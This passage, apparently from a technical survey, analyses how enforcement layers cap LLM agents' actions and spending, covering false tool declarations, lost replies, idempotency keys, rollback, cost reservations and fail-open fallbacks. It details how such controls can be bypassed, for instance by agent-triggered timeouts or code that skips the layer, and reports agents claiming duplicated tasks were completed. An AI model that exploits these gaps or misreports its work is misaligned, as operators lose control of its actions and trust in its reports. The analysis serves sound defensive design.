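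For the last two types, ClampAI marks T3 as "not applicable". The kernel approves these actions if the budget allows. It tests the rules on a copy of the state, and with no declared effects that copy is identical to the current state, so every rule that holds now still holds. A safer design would refuse any tool without a declaration and require tools that only read to declare "no effects" explicitly, though it would not catch false declarations.

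Agenra's proofs are machine-checked, but they assume that each tool's declared effects are accurate. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool in Agenra with fewer effects than it performs, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools. Each tool has a description in ordinary language, and the protocol has no built-in way to check it against the tool's code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and judged 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. They give the example of a weather tool that also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

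A language model made these judgements, so the figure depends on the model's accuracy. The figure also doesn't directly measure the danger to an enforcement layer. The most common fault was overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description promises, which can break the backup rule but not a limit on emails. A layer also works from machine-readable declarations that are separate from the tool's description, although an operator who writes them from that description will copy its mistakes.

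### When nobody knows whether the call worked

Even when a tool is declared accurately, the layer may be unable to determine whether an action took place. Suppose the policy allows one email. The agent requests it, the mail service sends it, and the network loses the reply. The layer reports a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a split between the response channel, which carries the answer back to the agent, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world.

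The layer can charge the quota when it sends the request or when it receives confirmation. Here is what follows if the agent tries again:

```
event                             charge on attempt   charge on confirmation
layer sends the first request     quota used: 1       quota used: 0
service emails, reply lost        quota used: 1       quota used: 0
layer reports a timeout           quota used: 1       quota used: 0
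agent asks again                  refused             allowed
service emails, reply arrives     -                   quota used: 1
emails the recipient gets         1                   2
```

Let n be the number of requests sent, e the number of emails delivered and s the number of confirmed successes. If the service sends at most one email per request and confirms only what it has done, then:

```
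s ≤ e ≤ n
```

If the enforcement layer counts every attempt against the quota, the number of actions the service carries out also stays within the quota. With a quota of one, the recipient gets the email at most once, and possibly never, because a request lost on the way still uses up the quota. If the layer counts only confirmed actions, the quota doesn't limit unconfirmed ones. This supports "at least once" if something keeps retrying and the service eventually acts and confirms, but the recipient may get several copies.

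Agenra counts a tool call against the limit before the tool runs and never reverses the count. Dyad, the app builder whose quota change Shivakumar and colleagues tested, restores a user's quota when a message fails, which is fair to someone with a free quota of messages. If the same rule were used to limit emails, it would allow duplicates whenever an email had gone out but a timeout was counted as a failure.

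A layer could refund only when the service reports that it did nothing, but the layer then has to identify which errors mean that. A "too many requests" error usually means the service did nothing, while a general server error can appear after the service has acted.

The inequality e ≤ n can also fail, because some networks deliver one request twice, so that a single attempt produces two emails. Agenra's theorem is worded to allow for this kind of limit. It guarantees that the layer dispatches at most one send, not that at most one email arrives.

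### Checking before a retry

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the Sent folder before retrying a timed-out request can't guarantee exactly one email if the original request may still be in progress after the timeout, for an unknown length of time. The proof compares a case in which the original request never takes effect with one in which the service carries it out δ seconds after the timeout.

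1. Take any strategy that always completes the task within T seconds when the original request is lost. It has to resend within T seconds, because nothing else will produce the email.
2. The Sent folder shows new emails only after a delay of λ seconds. Until δ + λ seconds after the timeout, every check therefore gives the same result in both cases.
3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the strategy resends in the second case too.
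4. The service then carries out the original request as well, and the recipient gets two emails.

If the operator knows that no request stays in progress for more than Δ seconds, the layer can wait Δ + λ seconds and then check, but few services publish such a limit.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an email is not. An idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request, makes operations like sending an email safe to repeat. The service executes the request at most once, and if it arrives again with the same label, the service returns the original result.

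If a client resends a request with the same key until the service confirms it, the request takes effect exactly once. It takes effect at least once because the client keeps trying until it gets a confirmation, and at most once because every attempt carries the same key. Since repeats have no further effect, the layer can count each key only once against its quota.

| Method | At most once | At least once |
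|---|---|---|
| Charge on the attempt, no refund | Yes, if each request takes effect at most once | No |
| Charge on confirmation, retry until confirmed | No | Yes, if the service eventually acts and confirms |
| Retry with the same key until confirmed | Yes, if the service executes each key at most once | Yes, if the service eventually acts and confirms |

With the key method, the guarantee depends partly on the service. If the service deletes keys after a day, a retry on the second day sends another email. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and a rounded timestamp. Two requests for the same email therefore get different keys if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and an intentional second email gets the same key as the first if both fall within the same rounding interval.

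Li tested nine models on simulated mail, billing and other services in 25,930 runs. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 56% when the request was still in progress. It was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because no error appeared to prompt a check.

Letting agents attach a key to every write reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. A layer can prevent both errors by attaching the key itself and reusing it for retries. Waiting worked less well when delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting on the assumption that delays would not exceed one hour gave exactly-once results in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run.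 Keys attached by a wrapper gave exactly-once results in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

The experiments also include a version of the hidden retry loop from the section on correct implementations. A client library that silently repeats failed requests lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Charging on the attempt does not prevent this if the library sits below the layer, because the layer counts one attempt while the library sends up to four requests.

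The layer also cannot rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A wrapper advertised as checking before any retry made one strong model less cautious. It asked the human operator for help less often and retried more, and its duplicate rate on requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

### Why rollback does not unsend an email

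ClampAI's claim of exact rollback (T7) covers only the recorded state. If sending an email added 1 to `emails_sent`, rollback restores the counter's old value, but the recipient still has the email.

In this case, the counter is correct before the rollback and too low afterwards. If an operator marks emails as reversible, repeated rollbacks can defeat a limit of 100 emails, just as refunds for summaries defeated the spending limit earlier. Operators should therefore mark an action as reversible only if the program can reverse its effects in the world.

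*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, distinguishes local changes from external effects. It can restore a file from a saved copy, but it can only delay, audit or compensate for a message or a call to an outside service. Compensating means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a mistaken charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces the technique to 1987 work by Garcia-Molina and Salem on sagas, which are long database transactions divided into steps. SagaLLM, a recent system for language models, prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure.

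*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines its transactions so that the effects of an unsuccessful task are "rolled back or compensated for to ensure that no invalid side effects remain". This is possible for a database row but not for a confidential email that someone has read, because a correction adds a second email without removing the first. For the same reason, Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

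A compensating action is an ordinary call, so it can time out, and the enforcement layer may refuse it because the failed task has used up the budget. An operator who relies on refunds or corrections should reserve some of the budget for them. Many systems have no way to undo anything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Trusted sources that are wrong

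A layer also depends on outside services for facts. In Agenra's report-sending task, the agent may send the report only to the address that a designated directory returns for Alice. This policy prevents an attacker from substituting another address through a document the agent reads. But if the attacker changes Alice's entry in the directory, the layer approves sending the report to the attacker, and the policy still holds because the recipient matches the address the directory returned.

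As a partial safeguard, Agenra blocks sending to either address for the rest of the task if a second lookup returns a different address from the first. This catches an entry that changes between two lookups, but not one that was wrong from the start. An operator could require a second source, such as the customer database, to agree with the directory. The guarantee would then depend on the two never being wrong in the same way, which is doubtful if one copies its entries from the other.

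The same dependence applies to functions that clean data. Agenra treats the output of its `Sanitize` function as public because the operator declared it public. If the function leaves a salary in the report, the layer treats the salary as public.

A declaration can also become false over time. Suppose an operator inspects a search tool in March and correctly declares that it sends queries to one search company. In April the tool's developer adds an analytics service that receives a copy of each query. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the layer keeps approving the calls. The theorem and the layer's code haven't changed, but one of the theorem's assumptions is now false. Shi and colleagues list this kind of feature drift and outdated documentation among the ordinary causes of inconsistent descriptions.

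Operators can pin the version of software they run and inspect each update, but a remote service can change without any update on their side. MCP lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Li notes that the protocol treats this only as a hint.

### Remedies and what they assume

Reconciliation compares the layer's record with the real state. ClampAI describes a component that does this on a schedule and halts the program if the two differ. In the deletion example, it could find that 100 files are missing when the record shows only one deleted. It can't restore them, and the damage depends on how often it runs. If it runs after every ten actions, 1,000 files could be deleted before the first comparison.

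Metere requires the observable side effects of a run to match the approved and executed entries in the log one to one, so two emails with only one entry would fail. He argues that static checks can establish this match in advance, but his argument assumes that the log correctly records every executed effect. A false declaration or a lost reply can make that assumption false, so the log must still be compared with the actual side effects.

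Reconciliation assumes the layer can observe the real state completely and in time. A comparison made while a request is still in progress will miss its effect. If other people use the same disk, the layer needs to know which deletions they made, or it will halt an agent that did nothing wrong. An unreliable check can be worse than none. In Li's experiments, strong models duplicated 31% of actions when the check lagged, but only 13% when there was no check, mostly because they then asked a simulated human operator. That operator always knew the answer, but a real one might not.

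Narrow actions, the earlier alternative to a shell, are also easier to declare accurately. For example, it is easy to describe a tool that does little more than delete a single named file. Metere also proposes analysing a tool's scripts before anyone runs them. The analysis computes a set that includes every effect a script could have, and rejects the script if any of those effects is undeclared. It may reject harmless scripts, but it should not miss an effect if the analyser handles the programming language correctly. The set doesn't record how often an effect occurs, so a script that emails a permitted address 100 times would pass. The analysis also can't examine code that runs on someone else's server.

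A sandbox limits a tool's real effects, regardless of its declared effects. If the deletion tool runs in a sandbox that contains only one file, it can destroy at most that file. This assumes that the sandbox has no exploitable flaw and that the operator has configured it correctly. The sandbox also does not constrain what outside services do with the requests they receive. Once a request reaches the mail service, a sandbox on the operator's machine cannot limit how many emails the service sends.

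Signed receipts leave a record that others can check, and their value depends on who signs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, with fingerprints of the input and output. The language model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the program has access only to what the tool returned. *CATP* (2026) signs the enforcement layer's decisions. These receipts show what the layer decided, but they can't independently prove that the machine carried out the decisions, or in what order.

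In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the record. If a request times out, the receipt could settle whether the service acted. A missing receipt leaves this unclear, because the service may be slow or may not have issued one.

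This design assumes that the service is honest and keeps its signing key safe. If a directory had a false entry for Alice, it would sign the false address, and the signature would confirm only that the address came from the directory. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts.

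## Cost accounting and what a spending limit bounds

In the ten-dollar example, a summary costs $3 because the operator's table lists it at $3. In reality, the second model's provider sets the price and can calculate it only after the call, from the token count, so the layer has to allow or refuse the call before anyone knows the cost.

### Reserving before the call

Hotels solve a similar problem by blocking an amount on a guest's card at check-in and charging the actual bill at checkout. An enforcement layer can do the same. Before the call, it sets aside an amount r, the reservation. After the call, it replaces r with the cost a that the provider reports, a step called settlement. For a model call, the reservation has two parts:

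```
r = (input price × estimated input tokens) + (output price × output cap)
```

The output cap is a token count sent with the request, and the provider stops generating text when the output reaches it. Suppose the second model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 150,000-token document then adds $0.75 and a cap of 20,000 output tokens adds $0.50, so the layer reserves $1.25.

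```
with lock:
    if settled + held + r > B: return refusal
    held = held + r
reply = call_model(request)
with lock:
    held = held - r
    settled = settled + cost_of(reply)
```

`held` is the total reserved for calls in flight, and `settled` is the total cost of finished calls. The invariant is settled + held ≤ B. Both totals start at 0, and a reservation goes through only if the new sum is at most B. Settling a call that reserved r and cost a changes the sum by a − r, which is zero or negative if no call costs more than its reservation. Under that condition, the invariant holds and settled spend never exceeds B.

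If the call raises an error, the code above never settles it, and its reservation stays in `held`. That is safe but ties up money the agent could have used. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, releases the reservation if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it settles at the maximum. It also separates reservations from preflight checks, which test whether a call would fit but hold nothing. Two calls can both pass a preflight check against the same money, which is the race between check and charge described earlier.

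### When a call costs more than its reservation

Now suppose a call can cost up to d more than its reservation. Settlement may then push the total above B. With at most k calls in flight at once, the excess still has a limit:

1. Take any moment and find the last reservation before it. Just after that reservation, settled + held ≤ B.
2. At most k calls were in flight then, and no call has started since.
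3. Each of those k calls adds at most d to the sum when it settles.
4. So settled spend is at most B + k·d.

With a budget of $10, eight calls in flight and d = $0.40, the limit is $13.20. Spending in the example can reach exactly that amount if eight reservations of $1.25 use up the $10 and each document turns out to have 230,000 tokens, which makes each call cost $1.65. With one call at a time, the limit would be $10.40.

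This bound doesn't depend on the total number of calls in the run, because settlement records each call's true cost and later checks include it. If the recorded costs are too low, the errors accumulate. For example, if 200 calls are recorded at $0.05 each but actually cost $0.45 each, the recorded total is $10 and the real total is $90.

Many cost controls reserve nothing. They compare the recorded total with the limit before each call and add the cost afterwards. This makes d equal to m, the cost of the most expensive call, so spending can reach B + k·m. With eight concurrent calls at $1.65 each, that is $23.20. With one call at a time it is $11.65, which may be good enough if calls are cheap compared with the budget.

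### Agent Contracts and budgets divided among agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a press report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. As a remedy, Ye and Tan propose a formal contract for each agent. The contract states the agent's inputs, outputs and skills, its resource limits and deadline, and the conditions for success and for stopping. It can set separate limits on tokens, web searches and dollars.

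For groups of agents, Ye and Tan add a conservation law, which requires that the agents' total consumption of each resource stay within the group's budget. A coordinator enforces it by dividing up to the full budget among the agents. But this limits total consumption only if every agent stays within its share, and the contracts can't ensure that. Ye and Tan acknowledge that token use is known only after a call returns, so a contract can block the next call but can't stop a single call from exceeding the limit. They describe the enforcement of cost ceilings as approximate.

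They report no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials with three-agent research teams, yet one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the system halted it. Both statements can be true if a violation means that the agents' shares add up to more than the team's budget. Suppose three agents split a budget of 100,000 tokens and each exceeds its share by 16,000. The team then uses 148,000 tokens, even though the shares add up to the budget.

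In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Contracts reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The budget was 50,000 tokens, so the budget check probably stopped very few runs. The contracts also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and gave the agents repeated updates on the remaining budget. These changes are more likely to explain the reduction in token use.

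### The incidents in Token Budgets

Khan's *Token Budgets* combines a library that makes reservations with the catalogue of 63 overruns mentioned at the start. He found 21 agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. He then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 are user-reported overruns, 28 are maintainers' acknowledgements that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a feature, and 5 are borderline.

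The largest loss in the catalogue, reported by one user, is about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Retry loops are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries. Khan found no case where developers fixed the problem before it cost at least one user money, though an issue tracker would seldom record such a case.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software. Khan acknowledges that it does not show how common they are, since he chose projects partly for having them. As a check, he took 20 popular projects without filtering for budget terms and found relevant issues in 12, but only one person classified them.

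The number 63 is also less certain than the agreement between raters suggests. Two raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but they were assigning labels such as "fixed bug" and "feature request". Khan notes that the 63 can't be recovered from those labels by a simple filter, so the kappa doesn't directly measure agreement on that number. Agreement on the causes of the incidents was much lower, at 0.44.

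### Assumptions and live tests

Apart from the limit on the size of a budget, Khan's theorem about the spending cap has four assumptions:

| Label | Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The estimate of input tokens is at least the number billed | The provider expands a tool description into more text |
| A6 | The billed output tokens do not exceed the cap sent with the request | The cap leaves out some of the output |
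| A7 | The cost used in settlement is at least the amount billed | The reply omits part of the usage |
| A8 | The prices in the operator's table are the ones the provider charges | The provider raises a price during the session |

The evidence for A1 is empirical. For models from OpenAI and Groq, the library estimates the number of tokens as the length of the whole request in bytes. For Anthropic's models, it also applies a safety factor of 2.0. The worst undercount in testing was a factor of 1.88, on nested tool descriptions, which leaves little room for a worse case.

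The theorem depends on A7 only because the library returns the unused part of the reserved amount after each call. If the library counted every call at the full reserved amount, the theorem would not depend on the provider's usage figures.

The main live test consisted of 160 runs with two models at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. No run exceeded its cap, and the library refused no call it should have allowed. (The section on tests discusses what zero failures can establish.) Khan measured spending by the usage providers reported, so the runs could have exposed a failure of A1 or A6, but not of A7.

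Khan also compared the library with five other setups on a task that makes an agent retry, with a cap of $0.02. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Three limit steps rather than dollars, and two count dollars but check after the call. The library never exceeded the cap, but in his single-agent tests neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate. The benefit therefore came from reserving budget before the call, which any language can do. Agent Contracts, which also refused calls in advance, stayed within a $0.02 cap in his tests too.

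A low cap can make the results look better than they are. With a cap of $0.0054, spending stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, but only because the library blocked the first call each time, so the agent did nothing.

### What Rust's ownership types prove

Rust gives every value a single owner. In Khan's library, the operation `spend` takes ownership of a budget and returns a smaller one together with a receipt for the reservation:

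```
let (rest, receipt) = budget.spend(125)?;
let again = budget.spend(125)?;        // the compiler rejects this line
```

After the first line, the program can no longer use `budget`, only `rest`. Similarly, `split` consumes one budget and returns two that add up to the original. No operation copies a budget. Such types are called affine, meaning that the program may use each value at most once. It may discard a budget without using it, which can only reduce spending.

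The compiler's check establishes that a program with a budget of M units cannot spend or divide more than M on any path through the checked source code. This guarantee covers bookkeeping, but whether a unit in the program corresponds to enough money on the provider's bill depends on A1 and the other assumptions.

The check also has limits within the program. Code with permission to create budgets can create another, so the library allows budget creation only in files on a short list. A dependency can use Rust's `unsafe` features to copy a budget's bytes. Khan forbids these features in his own code but did not audit the dependencies, and he notes that a typical Rust agent project has more than 100 of them. Any code with the provider's key can also call the model without using a budget, which breaks complete mediation.

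In the earlier test with three child agents and a cap of 60 units, the Rust version divided the cap into three budgets of 20. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so no child could make a call, whereas the locked Python counter allowed one. With a cap of 100 units, the Rust version gave each child 33 and all three calls went ahead.

These results concern the source code. It remains a conjecture that the compiled program also respects the cap, because nobody has written a refinement proof linking the compiled code to the abstract budget. Khan estimates that this proof would take one person about twelve months. He checked the abstract description with several proof tools, but this shows only that the description is consistent. The missing proof is probably a smaller concern than the token estimate, since Khan says the cap depends much more on that estimate than on the types.

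### The price of cautious estimates

Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean ratio of reservation to actual cost was 6.20 and the median was 2.51, so a minority of calls had very large reservations relative to their cost. A version that adapts to past calls lowered the median to 2.11. Asking for an exact token count before each call brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

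For example, suppose the budget is $10 and every call reserves $2.50 but costs $0.50. Only four calls can run at the same time, although the budget could pay for twenty. If the calls run one after another and the layer returns the unused $2.00 each time, it allows sixteen calls. It then refuses the next, because $8.00 + $2.50 is more than $10, and $2.00 remains unspent. If the layer never returned unused money, the agent would get only four calls, so the other twelve depend on the usage figures being right (A7).

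Khan's theorem includes the inequality Σrᵢ ≤ B, where rᵢ is the reservation for call i. In this example, the sixteen reservations add up to $40, which is more than B, so the inequality is true only if rᵢ means the part of the reservation that remains after the refund. The invariant settled + held ≤ B avoids this ambiguity.

The loss also appeared in practice when Khan added his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and ran 40 tasks with a cap of $0.05. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and spending stopped at $0.0404, about a fifth below the cap.

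### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models produce reasoning text before they answer. Providers charge for this text as output but may return only a summary of it, or none of it. The visible reply can therefore contain a small fraction of the billed tokens. Khan puts the number of hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the number of visible ones.

The bound would fail if the output cap covered only the visible answer. Suppose a summary has 2,000 visible tokens and 100,000 hidden ones. At $25 per million tokens, the output costs $2.55, and the input adds $0.75, so the call costs $3.30. The layer reserved only $1.25 for it. With a $10 budget, the layer would allow eight such calls at once, and together they would cost $26.40.

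Khan argues that reasoning models break assumption A6 in this way, and excludes them from his theorem. Current documentation from the main providers contradicts him. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the parameter `max_output_tokens` limits reasoning and visible output together. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes `max_tokens` in the same way and calls it a strict limit, including when the API returns none of the reasoning. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's platform, also calls it a hard limit on the total. A6 therefore holds for these models if the services behave as documented, and if the layer sends the right parameter and reserves money for the whole cap.

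In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty, an OpenAI employee, explained that `max_tokens` had meant both the number of tokens generated and the number returned. With the o1 models these numbers could differ, so OpenAI required a new parameter for those models. An older Anthropic guide, *extended thinking*, made an exception for models that reasoned between tool calls, allowing a reasoning budget larger than `max_tokens`.

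Khan's advice for reasoning models is also out of date. He recommends Anthropic's `budget_tokens` setting as the main control, but current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request that includes it. He also treats OpenAI's reasoning effort setting as a hard cap, but OpenAI says only that it guides how much the model reasons. Anthropic describes its own effort setting as soft guidance.

A strict cap makes the cost predictable but can waste money. OpenAI warns that if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. In a forum post, *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, a user described a test with a 400-token cap in which OpenAI billed all 400 tokens as reasoning and returned no output. The user complained that OpenAI withholds incomplete answers entirely and bills everything generated as reasoning. An agent that retries with the same cap may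 pay repeatedly without getting an answer until its budget runs out.

OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At the example's prices, the layer would reserve $0.625 for the output of every call, even if the typical answer has 500 tokens and little reasoning. Khan saw reservations 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such workloads.

Reserving for the full cap also protects against changes in the model. AWS notes that when an application moves from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, an unchanged request can start producing reasoning, which is billed. A reservation for the full cap already covers this charge, but one based on the average cost of past calls will be too small.

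### Charges that the record misses

Reasoning tokens at least appear in the usage figures, but other charges may not reach the layer correctly.

Programs often receive a reply as a stream, with the total usage arriving at the end. If a program cancels the stream before it ends, it may never receive that total, and Khan found that the client's count can then be too low. In that case, the layer should charge the full reservation, as *Agent libOS* does for unclear outcomes, rather than only the tokens it has counted.

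A provider can also change its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The same document may then produce more tokens, so a safety factor measured with the old tokenizer may be too small. If the usage reports are accurate, settlement corrects the error after each call, and the limit B + k·d still applies with a larger d.

An outdated price table is worse, because the layer uses the same table for reservation and settlement. If all prices rise by 25% and the table stays the same, the layer records $10 when the agent has spent $12.50. No later check corrects the difference, which grows in proportion to the budget.

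Tools can cost money too. If the search tool in the example sends queries to a company that charges $0.01 for each, the model provider's usage report will not include that charge. The layer has to reserve and record it separately, and all services have to draw on one budget. VERONICA-Core, the Python library with the "hard" cost ceiling, can track a budget for tools reached through MCP, but according to its documentation, each adapter keeps its own count. An operator who sets a limit of $2 on each of five adapters has therefore allowed $10 in total.

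The library's ceiling for model calls also relies on a cost estimate from the caller. In the documentation's example, the program makes three simulated calls, each with an estimated cost of $0.04. The simulated model returns only text, with no usage data, and the library records a total of $0.12. It would have recorded the same total if the real cost had been $0.40 per call.

### Recorded, reported and invoiced spend

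"Spending stays below $10" can refer to three different amounts, and each needs more assumptions than the one before:

| Amount | What it adds up | What keeps it within B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded spend | The settled entries in the layer's own record | No entry is larger than its reservation, and the code updates the record correctly |
| Reported spend | The token counts in the provider's replies, at the operator's prices | In addition, the layer records at least the reported cost of every call |
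| Invoiced spend | What the provider and the tool companies charge | In addition, the reports are complete, the prices are current, and the record includes every paid service |

The proof at the start of this section covers recorded spend. Khan says his bound applies to reported spend. Operators usually care about the invoice, which equals reported spend only if A7 holds.

A forum post, *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, describes a gap between these amounts. The user's program recorded usage only for successful calls. When a call failed, the program raised an error before saving anything and tried again. The user found about 256,000 tokens on the bill that the program had never recorded. The cause is unclear. Each request was capped at 300 tokens, so if the cap worked, producing that many output tokens would have taken more than 850 unrecorded calls. Nobody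 has verified the report, but a spending limit based on that program's records would not have counted any of those tokens.

Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage data in one agent framework, so A7 is known to fail. He simulated the consequences with cost data from 1,000 real calls and a cap of $0.02. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 137.9%. The library can't detect underreporting because it has no other source of usage information.

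The remedy is to periodically correct the record against the provider's billing data. In a simulation with usage reported at a fifth of its true level, doing this after every third call reduced the share of sessions over the cap to 59.3% and the average excess to 22.9%. Khan's library doesn't include this correction, which works only if the billing data arrive quickly, because the agent can keep spending until they do.

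### Limits enforced by the provider

Providers also enforce their own limits. One is the output cap, which applies to a single call. Others apply to a whole account. Khan lists spending limits for organisations at OpenAI and for workspaces at Anthropic, and an AWS feature that revokes access once spending passes a threshold. He considers these stronger than any limit in the customer's software because the customer's code can't bypass them. They also apply to calls that never pass through the enforcement layer, such as those from a plug-in that has the account's key.

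Account limits, however, can't give each of five agents its own $10 budget or cover spending across two providers. If a limit takes effect only after a call has pushed spending past a threshold, calls still in flight can add to the overspend, as can any delay in the provider's accounting.

A client-side layer can set finer limits and refuse a call before it is made, but only for calls that reach it. Khan's budgets exist within a single process, so agents on several machines would need a shared counter. He recommends using both kinds of limit, with the provider's as the outer one. For example, an operator could put five agents in their own workspace with a $60 provider limit and have the layer limit each agent to $10. If the layer's price table is wrong or some code bypasses the layer, the provider's limit still caps the loss at roughly $60.

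## Fallback behaviour and failure of the check

So far we have assumed that the enforcement layer can always carry out its check. In practice, the check can time out, or the counter it needs may be on another machine that has stopped responding. The program then does something else, called its fallback, which a proof about normal operation doesn't automatically cover.

### An argument over modes

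A mode is a way of operating with its own rules about which steps can happen. For example, the ten-dollar layer could have a normal mode that uses a counter on another machine and a fallback mode that uses a counter in its own memory. A switch takes the system from one mode to another without running any tool.

To prove that the policy holds in every run, choose an invariant I(m) for each mode m and show three things:

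1. The starting state satisfies the invariant of the starting mode.
2. In each mode m, every step from a state that satisfies I(m) obeys the policy and leads to a state that satisfies I(m).
3. Every switch from mode m to mode n takes a state that satisfies I(m) to one that satisfies I(n).

By induction, the current mode's invariant holds after any number of steps and switches, so no step breaks the policy.

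These conditions are also necessary, so if no choice of invariants meets them, some run breaks the policy. If no run breaks the policy, all three conditions hold when I(m) means "the system can reach this state in mode m", because the starting state is reachable and every step or switch from a reachable state leads to another reachable state.

Proving the policy for each mode separately does not prove that it holds across a switch between modes. Suppose each mode caps spending at $10. If the agent spends $10 in normal mode and the remote counter then fails, the local counter starts at zero and allows another $10. The agent has stayed within each mode's cap but can spend $20 in total. If the layer discards the local counter after each outage, every new outage allows another $10.

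### Failing closed and failing open

A layer fails closed if it refuses actions when it can't carry out the check, and it fails open if it lets them through. In code, the difference can be a single word:

```
try:             allowed = check(tool, arguments)
except Timeout:  allowed = False        # True would fail open
```

Suppose the check runs as a separate service and times out when the counter is at $9 and the agent has requested a $3 summary. A layer that fails open allows the call, so the total can reach $12. A layer that fails closed blocks the call and keeps the total within the cap, but it can waste budget, because the service may have charged for a call that fit within the cap before its reply was lost.

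Envoy, a widely used network proxy, has opposite defaults for two such checks. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, the proxy refuses requests when the service that authorises them is unavailable. When the service that limits the number of requests is unavailable, the proxy lets them through by default, according to the interface documentation on pkg.go.dev. That is reasonable for web traffic, where a brief excess does little harm, but an operator who uses the rate limiter to control spending should change the setting. A slow rate-limiting service is enough to trigger the fallback, since Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)* gives a default timeout of 20 milliseconds. ClampAI fails closed when a check is slow, because its kernel treats any rule evaluation that exceeds the operator's time limit, if one is set, as a violation.

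An agent may be able to cause a timeout, for example by sending thousands of proposals at once. A guarantee for every sequence of proposals has to cover that sequence too, so an operator can't treat failing open as a rare accident.

When an enforcement layer can't reach its counter, it must also either refuse or allow the request. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from many programs to model providers, has an optional setting that allows requests when the gateway can't reach its database, but not when the database returns an error. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* recommends this setting only for gateways on a private network. An operator can also make the gateway fail open by accident. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that without a database, the gateway has no spending total to compare with the global budget, so it doesn't enforce the budget and raises no error.

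When the call to the agent's own model fails, there is usually no proposed action for the layer to check. The agent loop can retry or stop without breaking the policy. The risk comes from code that chooses an action in the model's place.

A failed logging service doesn't affect the ten-dollar cap if the layer never uses the log to make decisions. VERONICA-Core separates enforcement from telemetry, so a telemetry failure doesn't change what it blocks. But if the policy is "no email without a log entry", the layer has to write the entry first and refuse the email if the write fails. The log can also serve as the spending counter, as in LiteLLM, which checks budgets against spending recorded in its database. During an outage, writes to that database can fail or arrive late, which makes the total too low.

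### Eight workers and one $10 cap

Suppose eight workers, each running its own copy of the layer, share a $10 budget and lose contact with the shared counter. If each falls back to a local counter with the full cap, and no one has spent anything yet, they can spend 8 × $10 = $80. If they have already spent s and each carries that figure into its local counter, the limit is:

```
total ≤ s + 8(B − s)
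```

With s = $6, the total can reach $38. If the local counters instead start at zero, the workers can spend $80 on top of s, for a total of up to $90.

LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis* describes the same effect in gateways without Redis, a fast data store that often holds shared counters. With four workers, a limit of 100 requests a minute allows 400. sofatutor's *Distributed Rate Limiting* describes a proxy that falls back to local counters when Redis is unavailable, but notes that N copies with separate counters can allow N times the limit.

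Giving each worker a fixed eighth of the budget ($1.25) enforces the $10 cap without communication, because the shares add up to $10. But no worker can afford a $3 summary, and each can make only one $1 call, so the group can use at most $8. If only one worker has anything to do, it spends $1 and the other $9 stays unused.

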